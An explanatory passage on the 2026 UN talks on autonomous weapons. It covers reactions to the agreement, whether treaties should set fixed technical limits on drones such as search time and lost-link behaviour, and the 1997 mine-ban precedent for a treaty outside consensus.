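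Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames Russia for the outcome, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also blames the United States and calls the agreement watered-down. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the agreement as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called it an "empty agreement".

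Russia's legal argument is partly right, because existing law already forbids attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a military target. But engineers can't work out from a general prohibition how long a drone may search or what it should do when its link fails. The 1996 protocol, by contrast, gave mine designers figures they could test their designs against.

Opponents could answer that fixed figures suit mines, which are much alike, but not drones. Thirty minutes of searching might be too long over a city and unnecessarily short over open sea. A treaty could instead require every autonomous weapon to have tested limits and a defined response to a lost link, and let each state set the values. Other governments would struggle to check compliance, because most of these features are software.

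Supporters of a treaty don't have to wait for consensus. Many governments thought the 1996 mines protocol was too weak, and in 1997 they agreed a complete ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way could be much stricter than anything the expert group produces by 2028, but it would probably not bind the states that build the most advanced weapons.
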